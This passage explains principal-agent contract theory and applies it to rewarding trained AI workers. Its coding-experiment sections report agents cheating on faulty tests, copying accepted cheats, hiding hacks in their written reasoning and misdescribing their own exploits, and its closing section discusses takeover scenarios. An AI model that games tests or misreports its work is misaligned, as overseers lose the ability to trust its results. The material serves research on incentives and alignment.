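Here u′ is how much the worker values a little more pay, f_L(x) and f_H(x) are the probabilities of outcome x under low and high effort, and λ and μ are positive constants that depend on the participation and incentive constraints. Since u′ falls as pay rises, the left side is larger when pay is higher. Pay is therefore above a fixed wage for outcomes more likely under high effort and below it for the others. In the obituary example, f_L/f_H is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a correct report and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a wrong one.

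The manager sets pay as if it were using the outcome to test statistically whether the worker had tried. Holmström called this surprising because, in the model, the manager chose the contract to make the worker try. It therefore already knows that the worker will try and has nothing to infer from the outcome.

### Which signals belong in the contract

The same formula determines whether pay should depend on a further signal y, such as a supervisor's note or a log file. Under Holmström's *informativeness principle*, using y in the contract can make both parties better off if and only if y carries information about the worker's action beyond what the outcome already reveals.

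In a second version of the repairman's job, the machine can also fail because of a part he does not maintain. If the manager can tell which part failed, the repairman should earn more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control. Other signals should be left out of the contract. If careful driving makes accidents rarer but does not affect how bad they are, an insurer learns nothing more about the driver's care from the size of the damage. A risk-neutral insurer should then charge a fixed deductible and pay for the rest, however large.

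A very noisy signal can still be worth using, because the manager can give it a small weight, which adds almost no risk. The signal can also be something the worker doesn't control. For example, the manager can use other workers' results on similar tasks to judge how much of a bad result was due to bad luck.

Holmström proved the principle for a risk-averse worker, but a signal can also help with a risk-neutral worker under limited liability, by reducing the rent. Suppose the manager can inspect the obituary worker's search log. A thorough worker always passes the inspection, and an idle one passes half the time, whether or not its report is right. If the manager pays only for correct reports that pass, an idle worker collects the bonus with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2. The smallest bonus that induces effort is now 3/0.7, or about 4.29, so the expected payment is 3.43 and the rent falls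 from 1 to 0.43. If a correct report is worth 6, the manager keeps 1.37 when it induces effort, compared with 1.2 when it lets the worker idle.

The proof does not establish how much a signal is worth, so an informative log may still cost more to inspect than it saves. Holmström also warned that an informative signal may not help if the manager uses only simple contracts.

### The case for a fixed share

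With more than two outcomes, the best contract can look strange. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen give an example with outcomes worth 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for which the best contract pays roughly 0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04 and 0. The worker earns most for the outcome worth 5 and nothing for the highest outcome, so a salesperson with this contract would cancel orders to earn more. The payments follow this pattern because they depend on what an outcome reveals about the worker's action as well as on its value.

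Managers more often use a *linear contract*, which gives the worker a fixed share α of its output. The bonus of 5 on a report worth 10 is a linear contract with α = 0.5. However, a fixed share generally leaves the manager with less than the best contract would. In another example from the same paper, idling always yields 1, while effort always yields 3 but costs the worker 4/3. The best contract pays 4/3 for an outcome of 3 and nothing otherwise, so the manager keeps 5/3. The smallest fixed share that induces effort is 2/3, which leaves the manager only 1 because the worker also receives a share of the output it would have produced by idling.

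One argument for linear contracts is that they are hard to game. Holmström described a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far short near the end of the month, or has already passed the target, she has a reason to push sales into the next month. With a fixed commission, one more sale is always worth the same to her. The size of the share can still reflect risk. In a model where output equals effort plus normally distributed noise, the best share is

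α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″)

where r measures the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise and c″ is how quickly further effort becomes more costly. If r = 2, σ² = 0.5 and c″ = 1, the worker should get half. If the variance doubles, it should get a third.

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers a manager that knows only some of the actions available to the worker. Suppose the manager gives the worker a third of the output and knows of an action that would earn the worker 400 on average. The worker may have other actions available, but would choose one only if it earned at least 400 on average. The manager's share is twice the worker's, so the manager can count on an average of at least 800. Carroll proved that no other fixed contract gives the manager a better guarantee than the best linear contract, which pays the worker a constant share of the output. The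 manager knows for certain only the minimum the worker will earn on average, and keeping the two incomes in a constant proportion is the most effective way to turn that into a minimum for itself.

The guarantee can be much lower than what the manager expects. In the obituary example, a half share leaves the worker 1 and the manager 4. If the worker also knows a trick that takes no effort and finds the right name with probability 0.21, it will use the trick instead of searching, because that earns it 1.05. The manager then also gets 1.05. A manager that cared only about its guarantee would offer a share close to zero and be sure of almost 2, even though the worker would make no effort. Carroll's result is a good reason to make a contract linear, but a manager with a fair idea of what its workers can do should not use it to set the share.

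Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, found that whenever the best linear contract gives the worker a positive share, the manager can raise its guarantee further by choosing at random among several linear contracts. This helps only if the manager regards randomising as protection against what it doesn't know.

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen also arrive at linear contracts, assuming that the manager knows the cost and average result of every action but not the probabilities behind the averages. A linear contract earns the manager the same amount under all probabilities consistent with those averages, and no other contract with non-negative payments has a better worst case than the best linear one. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, extends the idea to a worker who divides effort among several tasks. Linear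 contracts may not be optimal if the manager has definite beliefs about what it does not know, but *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) shows that they are close to optimal when the uncertainty is large enough.

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen also calculated how much a manager who knows everything can lose by using a linear contract. If the worker has n possible actions, the best contract can earn the manager up to n times as much as the best linear one. But losses on that scale require many actions that differ hugely in both their average results and their costs.

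Linear contracts are also easier to find by trial and error, which matters for a learned manager. A manager that sets the share slightly above the best one loses only a little. The survey by Dütting and colleagues reports bounds on the total loss over S rounds, compared with using the best contract from the start. For linear contracts, the loss grows roughly as S^(2/3). For general contracts with m outcomes, it grows at least as fast as S^(1−1/(m+2)). With ten outcomes and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the loss is about 10,000 for linear contracts and over 300,000 for general ones.

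### What effort costs a trained worker

Training pushes a neural network away from effort only if effort lowers its reward. The designer may subtract a penalty for every token or search, or use a discount factor that reduces the reward for later answers. Without such a penalty or discount, c(a) is zero and any positive bonus is enough to induce effort. But a company that rents out a model pays for every token the model generates, whatever the training reward was.

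Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, treat that company as the worker. Its action is its choice of model, and its cost is the model's expense per token times the average length of the model's answers. If the customer pays a fixed price per token, the company can earn more by secretly using a cheaper model, and the customer may attribute a poor answer to chance. Under their contracts, the customer instead pays according to an automatic quality score, and needs to know only a limit on the company's costs, not the exact amounts. In an experiment on conversation, the best of these contracts in which pay never falls as quality rises paid nothing for poor text, a fixed price for ordinary text and extra for exceptional text.

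Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, also let the worker decide how many tokens to spend. With x tokens, a model reaches an accuracy of

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach and k is how fast it gets there. If the worker receives a share α of the value and pays c per token, it spends nothing until α exceeds τ = c/(Mk). The manager's best share for a given model is √τ. If τ is 0.04, for example, the manager should offer 0.2. Accuracy is then 80% of M, whereas a single owner who paid for the tokens and kept all the value would go to 96%. It follows from their formulas that a worker on the manager's best share spends exactly half as many tokens as that owner would. The joint gain falls by about 12% in this case.

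A larger share can also persuade the worker to switch to a better, more expensive model. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to two small Llama models on mathematics problems and predicted that the worker would switch from the smaller to the larger at a share of 0.37. They then trained a simple learning algorithm to choose the model and the number of tokens. Its reward was its share of the accuracy minus the token cost, and it switched at 0.41. A second algorithm, acting as manager, learned a share close to the predicted best one by trying contracts on the trained worker. When the researchers instead prompted a stronger language model to act as the worker, it generally picked the right model but not the right number of tokens. The algorithms had learned from the payoffs, which may explain why they came closer to the theory.

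A network in training can refuse a bad contract only if its environment includes a way to do so, such as an action that ends the episode early with a reward of zero.

### When reward is free, and when it is not

Suppose that one laboratory owns both the manager and the obituary worker, and that a thorough search uses compute worth 3. The engineer subtracts 3 from the worker's reward for a thorough search and adds 5 for a correct report. Incentive compatibility still matters, because a bonus below 5 would train the worker to idle, but the bonus does not come out of anyone's budget. If a correct report is worth 6, a thorough search earns the laboratory 4.8 on average, or 1.8 after paying for compute, compared with 1.2 from idling. The laboratory therefore trains for the thorough search, which a manager paying real money would not buy. The worker's average reward still includes the "rent" of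 1, but the laboratory does not spend any money on it.

The limited liability constraint can also be dropped when the worker is a network. A reward of 2 for a correct report and −3 for a wrong one has the same gap of 5, so it favours the thorough search just as much, although the worker's average reward after the penalty is −2. An employee would refuse these terms, but a network would learn to avoid them only if it could end the episode for a reward of zero.

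The engineer can do better than a fixed bonus by setting the worker's reward to the full value of a correct report minus the actual cost of the compute. The worker's reward then equals the joint gain, so its best policy is the first best in every row of the table. This amounts to selling the worker the project without charging for it. A manager who gave an employee the full 10 would have nothing left, but an engineer can count the same 10 in the manager's reward as well. Because reward is free to the engineer, a bonus can induce too much effort as easily as too little. A fixed bonus of 5, for example, would make the worker search thoroughly even for reports worth only 4, which wastes compute.

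The conflict between insurance and incentives also largely disappears. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises the average reward, so it is risk neutral, and the engineer does not have to compensate it for bearing risk. Noise in the reward still slows learning, so an informative signal such as the search log remains useful, mainly because it helps the algorithm learn sooner which actions work.

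The rent returns when a reward uses up something the manager values. If the reward is money paid to another company, the table applies unchanged. The rent also returns if the manager rewards a worker with processor time that the worker's owner can use for other jobs, because that time is no longer available to the manager's other workers.

A payment can also come out of another agent's reward. In the system of Ivanov and colleagues, the manager's own reward falls by whatever it pays. If an engineer trained a manager this way on reports worth 6, the manager would learn to let the worker idle, because its reward would then be 1.2 instead of 0.8. That is the right behavior if the payments are real money. If the laboratory owns both agents, the payments cost it nothing, and the engineer has created a rent problem by subtracting them. Counting payments at three quarters of their size would remove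 the problem in this example, since 0.75 × 4 = 3, the true cost of the search.

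## Rewards that measure only part of what the manager wants

An engineer who owns the worker can avoid most of the problems of hidden effort by setting the worker's reward to the full value of its work minus the cost of compute. But someone first has to express that value as a number, which is easy when the work produces a name that a grader can check and hard for most software. Suppose the manager wants a program that handles every input its customers might supply, but has tests for only twenty of them. If the reward is the number of tests passed, the worker can earn it by writing a correct program or by fitting the program to those twenty inputs.

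### Two tasks and one measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how to pay a worker when a job has several parts and the manager can measure only some of them. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the skills on the tests and neglect curiosity and writing. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils answers to the statewide test to try to improve her rating.

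For the coding worker, let t₁ be the effort it puts into passing the tests and t₂ the effort it puts into correctness beyond them. The manager sees only t₁ plus some noise, and pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of measured performance. The model assumes that people like working up to a point, so the worker puts some effort into both tasks even without a bonus. As long as it keeps working on both, the best bonus is

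α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the manager of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the cost of further effort on each task rises as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. As before, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. When the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive and the manager subtracts B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ to account for the correctness lost because of the bonus. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

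Suppose the worker is risk neutral, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1, and C₁₂ is 0.5. Raising the bonus by 1 adds 1.33 units of effort on the tests and removes 0.67 units of effort on correctness. A unit of effort on the tests is worth 1 to the manager. The table shows the best bonus for different values the manager might place on correctness, and what happens to the joint gain if the manager ignores correctness and sets the bonus to 1.

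| Worth of a unit of effort on correctness | Best bonus | Change in joint gain from a bonus of 1, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.33 |

The negative bonus in the last row would pay the worker for failing tests. A programmer can break a working program without effort, so in practice the manager would do best with no bonus.

The case against a bonus is even stronger if the worker has a single stock of attention and does not care which task it goes to, because any positive bonus then moves all of that attention to the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best linear contract is a fixed wage. The worker then puts in the hours it doesn't mind working and divides them as the manager asks. A fixed wage is best even for a risk-neutral worker. Selling the project to the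 worker would normally solve the incentive problem in that case, but the manager cannot sell a project whose returns come to the manager and which nobody can measure.

Besides adjusting pay, a manager can split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one worker with a strong bonus and the rest to another on flat pay. It can also forbid an activity instead of rewarding the alternatives. For a coding worker, this might mean making the test files impossible to edit. The same problem arises with the manager's own reward, since a bonus for delegating may lead the manager to create workers it doesn't need.

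The model also fits a puzzling difference in pay at the fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive. A strong reward for sales might lead a salaried manager to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, but it does not have this effect on a franchisee, who owns that value.

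### What a weak reward means in training

Weakening a network's reward is less simple than lowering a bonus. If passed tests are all that the training counts, multiplying the reward by 0.1 makes no difference to which policy is best. A reward is weak only in comparison with something else. When engineers train language models, this is usually a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the standard formula for the result:

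new probability of answer y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β)

r(y) is the reward for the answer, and β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty acts like a cost of effort, and the earlier behaviour corresponds to what an employee does on a fixed wage.

For example, a model might solve a hard programming problem correctly 0.1% of the time before training, pass the tests by cheating 1% of the time, and fail otherwise. The reward is 1 for passing. With β = 1, the formula gives a cheating rate of 2.7%. With β = 0.1, which makes the reward ten times as strong, the model cheats 90.5% of the time and solves the problem 9.1% of the time. On an easier problem that it already solves half the time, with the same initial 1% cheating rate, the model writes a correct program 98% of the time when β = 0.1.

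The reward gives correct and cheating programs the same score, so it cannot change the ratio between them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loss of information, because a reward compresses everything people care about into one number, and a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same. A strong reward for passing tests is therefore fairly safe where honest success is already common. On hard problems it mostly teaches the model to cheat, but a flat reward would leave the model failing almost every time. An employer can rely on a fixed wage only because the employee already does some of the unmeasured work, and a trained worker must also have learned to do such work somewhere.

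Exaggerating a reward can also help when it measures the right thing. In an example from *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values them at 1 and 2. Training on those values with β = 1 raises the neutral answer only to 23%, whereas rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. The paper proves that if rewards must lie between 0 and some limit B, the best scheme gives B to every answer above a threshold and 0 to those below. The limit keeps the model close enough to its earlier behaviour to prevent reward hacking. This approach assumes that the designer knows which answers the user prefers. If the designer knows only which programs pass the tests, the same scheme gives the full reward to programs that pass by cheating.

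### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, doubt that better engineering, with more tests and more terms in the reward, can ever be enough to prevent misspecified rewards. They call such rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" and compare them with contracts between people.

A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can rarely write one, because nobody can foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, and a court cannot verify everything that matters. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court decide when more is known. Designers of reward functions face much the same difficulties. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing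 game, and the program circled a few targets without finishing the race. In other cases, designers know what they want but not how to compute it. They can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without crashing, but they cannot easily reward it for being considerate to other drivers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask why incomplete contracts work as well as they do. Suppose an employer pays a woman for each box she carries across a room, and a vase later appears in her path. A robot whose reward counts only boxes will knock the vase over. The woman walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that the employer could charge her for the breakage or dismiss her, that other employers might hear of it, and that she would feel bad. Courts and custom also supply terms that the contract leaves out, and some of these protect her. For example, she need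 not finish the job if the employer locks her out.

They argue that writing the community's norms into the reward would be as hopeless as writing the complete contract. A general penalty for disturbing things fails too. The boxes may hold equipment for badly injured patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it would hurt their chances of recovery.

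An AI worker would need two abilities in place of courts and custom: predicting how the people around it would judge an act in the circumstances, and counting an expected bad judgment as a loss. Guilt and shame make people count it as a loss even when nobody can punish them. Damages and dismissal are harder to transfer to a machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether ambiguous cases will also need special legal institutions. Some legal scholars have begun to study the legal side of the problem. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), for example, applies both the common law of agency and the economic theory to AI agents.

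They also suggest rewarding a system for wider results, which they compare to selling it the firm. A program that labels photographs for a social network could earn reward for the network's size, its advertising revenue and its press coverage. An offensive label would then lower the reward even if nobody had thought to forbid it. But these results arrive late and depend on thousands of other decisions, so credit assignment becomes much harder.

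Predicting people's judgments has become much easier since 2018. A current language model can explain why a programmer should not fit a program to its tests, but it may not give that judgment any weight while working on a task. Two experiments from 2026 provide evidence on whether it does.

### Faulty tests and a sentence about acceptance

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents programming problems whose test files each contained one wrong answer, so every correct program failed a test. The instructions explicitly prohibited special treatment of the test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by making the faulty test pass.

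Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. Before submitting, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, with automatic labels showing which submissions had been accepted. In the first round the record was empty, yet 33% cheated.

The team instructions stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. The lone agents had not seen this sentence, and a further experiment separated its effect from the effect of being in a team.

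| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Alone, first experiment | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with the sentence | 133 of 408 (33%) |
| Alone, with the sentence | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| In a team, empty record, without the sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| In a team, later rounds, only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, later rounds, an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

These agents had fixed weights and received no reward, so acceptance could not have trained them. Knowing from the sentence which measure counted was enough to make many of them disregard a written rule.

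In later rounds, an accepted cheat could serve as permission to cheat or simply show agents how to pass. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but copying remained common. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The agents did look beyond their instructions to what their group accepted, much as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped machines would, but an automatic check with a faulty test had decided what the group accepted.

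The effect partly carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and showed every agent the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

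Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted anything. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82% copied one labelled as accepted.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and fourteen of the seventeen experiments used only OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

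### Hacks that one agent learns and others copy

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used reinforcement learning to produce agents that cheat, whereas Vaid's agents were not in training. They then put the cheating agents to work with agents without this training. To produce the cheating agents, they gave four open-weight models documents about how the testing software works and trained them for 500 steps on hard programming problems. The reward came mainly from an automatic tester with known weaknesses. They used a stricter tester, which had no effect on the reward, to check whether a program really solved its problem.

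All four models learned to exploit the weak tester. In their written reasoning, two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks, and a Llama and a Gemma model hid or disguised nearly all of theirs. In a related experiment, the instructions described the exploits. When the researchers asked one trained model about them, it still recognised them as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

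Two of the trained models, a Qwen and a Gemma, then served as sources of example programs. Another model received several of one source's passing programs for other problems and had to write a program for a new problem. The table gives the percentage of that model's programs that were confirmed hacks, meaning that they contained a known exploit, passed the weak tester and failed the strict one.

| Model receiving the examples | 3 examples, Qwen source | 10 examples, Qwen source | 10 examples, Gemma source |
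|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

A low figure can mean that the model was unwilling to cheat or that it could not work out how. It can also leave out hacks that appear in later attempts. With ten examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 produced a hack in 24.9% of the cases where its first attempt failed and it could revise its program using the tester's error messages.

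Hu and colleagues also derive a condition for a rare hack to spread along a chain in which each agent learns from the passing programs of the one before it:

R = kθ₁/u₀

Here k is the number of example programs, θ₁ is the chance that an agent adopts the hack when exactly one example contains it, and u₀ is the chance that the agent solves the problem honestly when no example contains it. The hack spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1, R is 1.25 if agents solve 40% of problems honestly and 0.63 if they solve 80%. Hacks spread more easily on harder problems because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute them. In one chain on hard problems, the share of hacks grew after the original source had left, and the comments justifying them became more persuasive.

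A manager can pass on a hack without writing any code. Llama-3.3-70B had copied nothing from the Qwen source's example programs, but it produced a hack on 16% of problems when the source only wrote plans for other models to carry out. The rate rose to 41% when both planner and coder could revise their work after feedback, and it was zero with an untrained planner. Claude Opus 4.7 was far less susceptible to plans than to code, at 6% and 10%.

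In another test, a manager assigned each problem to one of four coders after seeing the coders' earlier programs and test results. Several of the models that acted as manager chose the cheating coder more often than they had chosen the same coder before it learned to cheat. These managers did not themselves cheat, but they relied on the coders' records of passed tests, and the cheating coder had a good record.

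A separate model that reviewed each program blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewer models did worse when they could see that a program had passed the weak tester. They evidently gave that result too much weight, because in Holmström's theory an extra signal can never hurt a manager who weights it correctly.

### What the theory implies about AI risk

Some researchers worry that the same failure could occur across a whole economy. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes a slow catastrophe in which society pursues goals that are easy to measure at the expense of those that matter more. For example, trial and error can teach a machine to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is quick to check, but it is much harder to train a machine to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would bring about the society he wants. In Christiano's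 scenario, companies increase their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce the number of complaints without making people safer. Training may also produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these might eventually take control abruptly.

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, read this as a claim about agency rents, the part of workers' pay that exceeds their costs. Economists have studied such rents at length and usually find them modest. Hanson thought it plausible that rents grow roughly in proportion to the work, so that AI workers who produce twice as much collect about twice the rent and their managers still gain. He added that the literature has not found smarter workers to be more troublesome, and that rents stay limited even though its models typically assume perfectly rational workers. He suggested that a twelve-year-old monarch is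 probably better off with capable advisers than with dull ones. Hanson argued that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to show why, though he did not claim to have refuted Christiano.

Carlier and Davidson put the objection to Christiano and report his answer in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). He said his scenario needs only ordinary rents. AI systems would collect them over many years and become rich as a group, while people also became richer. The harm would come later, when people found they had a small share of influence over the future, or lost a conflict with the systems they had enriched. In Hanson's example, each adviser may serve the monarch well, and the monarch may still end up ruling in name only. Principal-agent theory can estimate an adviser's earnings but does not cover how he uses them.

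This reply weakens Hanson's objection, but it assumes that AI systems can keep what they earn. A model reset after every task saves nothing, and its owner gets whatever it earns. Carlier and Davidson also point out that an AI is much easier to copy than a skilled employee, so competition between copies might keep the rents low.

They also looked at whether the existing models apply to very capable workers. The manager in these models is usually fully rational, and any limits on reasoning are the worker's. After a long search and conversations with contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the manager's reasoning was more limited than the worker's. Hanson's observation that smart workers cause only modest losses therefore comes mostly from models in which the manager is just as smart.

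Most of the models also assume that the manager knows everything the worker could do. The economist Daniel Garrett, when consulted, described a manager who rewards a worker for reducing carbon dioxide, unaware that one way to do it is a chemical reaction that would indirectly kill everyone. The manager has then given the worker an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett thought economists had paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumptions. Carroll's argument for linear contracts allows for unknown actions, but it protects only the manager's share of the measured output, so it would not help if the harm were not measured.

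The models also generally assume that somebody can enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected to Hanson's argument because courts and police might be unable to restrain a powerful AI. Carlier and Davidson were less worried, because they expected people to stop using AI systems that they could not hold to an agreement. That would require people to notice the problem while they could still manage without the systems. The coding experiments give some reason to doubt this, because the automatic testers kept accepting work that nobody had really done.

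Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports Christiano's claim that a strong reward for what is measurable draws effort away from everything else. But the manager in the model foresees this and weakens the reward, so the manager never does worse than with flat pay. The losses in the table above occur only because the manager overlooks correctness. Christiano's scenario therefore requires managers that fail to see what their measures leave out, or that see it and cannot stop using those measures, perhaps because their competitors use them too. It also requires machine learning to widen the gap between easy and hard goals beyond what companies and governments already live with, a premise that *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* specifically questions.

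Hanson's argument depends on rents staying modest even when the worker understands the task better than the manager does. Hu and colleagues' experiments do not settle whether they do. Most of the smaller models hardly ever copied the example hacks, possibly because they could not. Claude Opus 4.7 copied them 85% of the time, and GPT-5.5 almost never did. Greater ability gives a worker more ways to cheat, but these two capable models differed too much for ability alone to explain how often they cheated.

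## Dividing a team reward among several workers

The tests in the coding experiments showed whose program had failed, but in the search for the novelist, a wrong answer does not show which of the three workers was careless. A firm that cannot tell who was careless can pay its workers only according to the joint result. In 1982, Holmström proved that if the firm pays out exactly what the team produces, no way of dividing the money gets everyone to work as hard as they should.

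### Why shares that add up are too weak

Let worker i put in effort a_i at a cost of v_i(a_i), and let x be the value of what the team produces. A sharing rule gives worker i the amount s_i(x). Budget balance requires that

s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + s_n(x) = x for every x

At the first best, a little more effort from any worker adds exactly as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i)

But the worker compares the cost with the increase in its own pay, so it stops where

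s_i′(x) · ∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i)

The two conditions agree only if s_i′(x) = 1, which means each worker receives the full value of any extra output. If the shares add up to x, their slopes add up to 1, so with two or more workers the slopes cannot all be 1.

This argument works only for smooth sharing rules, but a firm might prefer a rule with jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on Holmström's paper of the same name, gives a proof that covers those rules too. Suppose output falls short of the first best by a small amount ε. Any one of the n workers could have caused this by slacking, and the effort saved would have been worth about ε to that worker. The firm cannot tell who slacked, so to deter them all it must cut each worker's pay by at least about ε. The cuts would total at least about nε, but under budget balance total pay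 can fall only by ε.

The theorem assumes that pay depends only on total output, and that the workers are risk neutral and choose their efforts without seeing each other's. Output rises smoothly with each worker's effort, with no increasing returns, and costs rise smoothly at a constant or growing rate. At the first best, everyone makes some effort and the output is worth more than it costs. The efforts must also form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no worker can gain by changing its own effort alone. The theorem does not require limited liability, since Border's proof allows the firm to fine its workers.

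Suppose output equals the workers' total effort, and effort a costs a worker a²/2. The joint gain, which is output minus total costs, is highest when everyone chooses an effort of 1 (the first best). With two partners, output is then 2 and total costs are 1, so the joint gain is 1. If they split the output equally, each maximises half the output minus their own cost and chooses an effort of 1/2. Output is then 1, each partner's cost is 1/8, and the joint gain is 3/4. With n equal partners, each chooses an effort of 1/n.

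| Partners | Effort of each | Output | Joint gain, equal shares | Joint gain, first best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 |

Output stays at 1 however many partners join, because each newcomer reduces the others' effort by as much as it contributes. The loss can be worse if the partners' efforts make each other more productive, because one partner's low effort then gives the others even less reason to work (Kirstein and Cooter, 2006, *Sharing and Anti-Sharing in Teams*). Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only the joint output, and that American survey data on employment fit this pattern.

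### Remedies for a firm

The firm can withhold all pay unless output reaches the first-best level, which is 2 for the two partners. Suppose each receives 0.8 if it does. If one partner puts in an effort of 1, the other's best response is to match it, since this earns 0.8 at a cost of 0.5 and any smaller effort earns nothing. More generally, Border shows that a group penalty like this supports the first best if each payment exceeds the worker's cost and the payments total less than the output.

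The penalty breaks budget balance, so someone outside the team must take the money the partners do not receive. If the partners could keep it, they would want to share the output after narrowly missing the target, and the threat would not deter anyone. Both partners idling is also an equilibrium, because one working alone would need an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.8. And if output depends partly on luck, a hard-working team can lose its pay.

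Kirstein and Cooter give the outsider a different role, which they call *anti-sharing*. The outsider takes the output, pays each worker the output's full value and charges each a fixed fee. A worker then gains the full value of its extra effort, so both partners choose an effort of 1. The outsider receives an output worth 2 and pays out 4, so a fee of 1 from each partner lets it break even. Each partner keeps 0.5 after its costs, for a total of 1, which is the first best. This amounts to selling the whole project to every worker at once. One drawback is that the outsider loses n − 1 units for every extra unit of output, so it would profit from sabotaging the team.

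A team member that takes this role stops working, because it must pay out at least as much as it receives for any output it adds. In a team of three, the other two each put in an effort of 1 and the joint gain is 1, which is still better than the 0.83 from equal shares. In a team of two, the joint gain is only 0.5, compared with 0.75 from equal shares. The arrangement fails completely if the team needs a contribution from every member to produce anything.

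In 1972, Alchian and Demsetz proposed that one person monitor the workers and keep whatever output remains after paying them, which gives that person a reason to monitor carefully. Kirstein and Cooter note that the monitor in this account observes the workers perfectly. Effort is then not hidden, so the theorem no longer applies.

The firm may not need to observe effort if it can measure several aspects of the output. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that, for a team of n workers, an efficient, balanced rule without negative payments almost always exists if the number of effort choices divided by n − 1 is smaller than the number of measures. If each worker makes one choice, this condition requires two measures for three workers and three measures for two workers. With enough measures, the firm can generally identify at least one worker who could not have caused a shortfall, and give that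 worker what the others forfeit.

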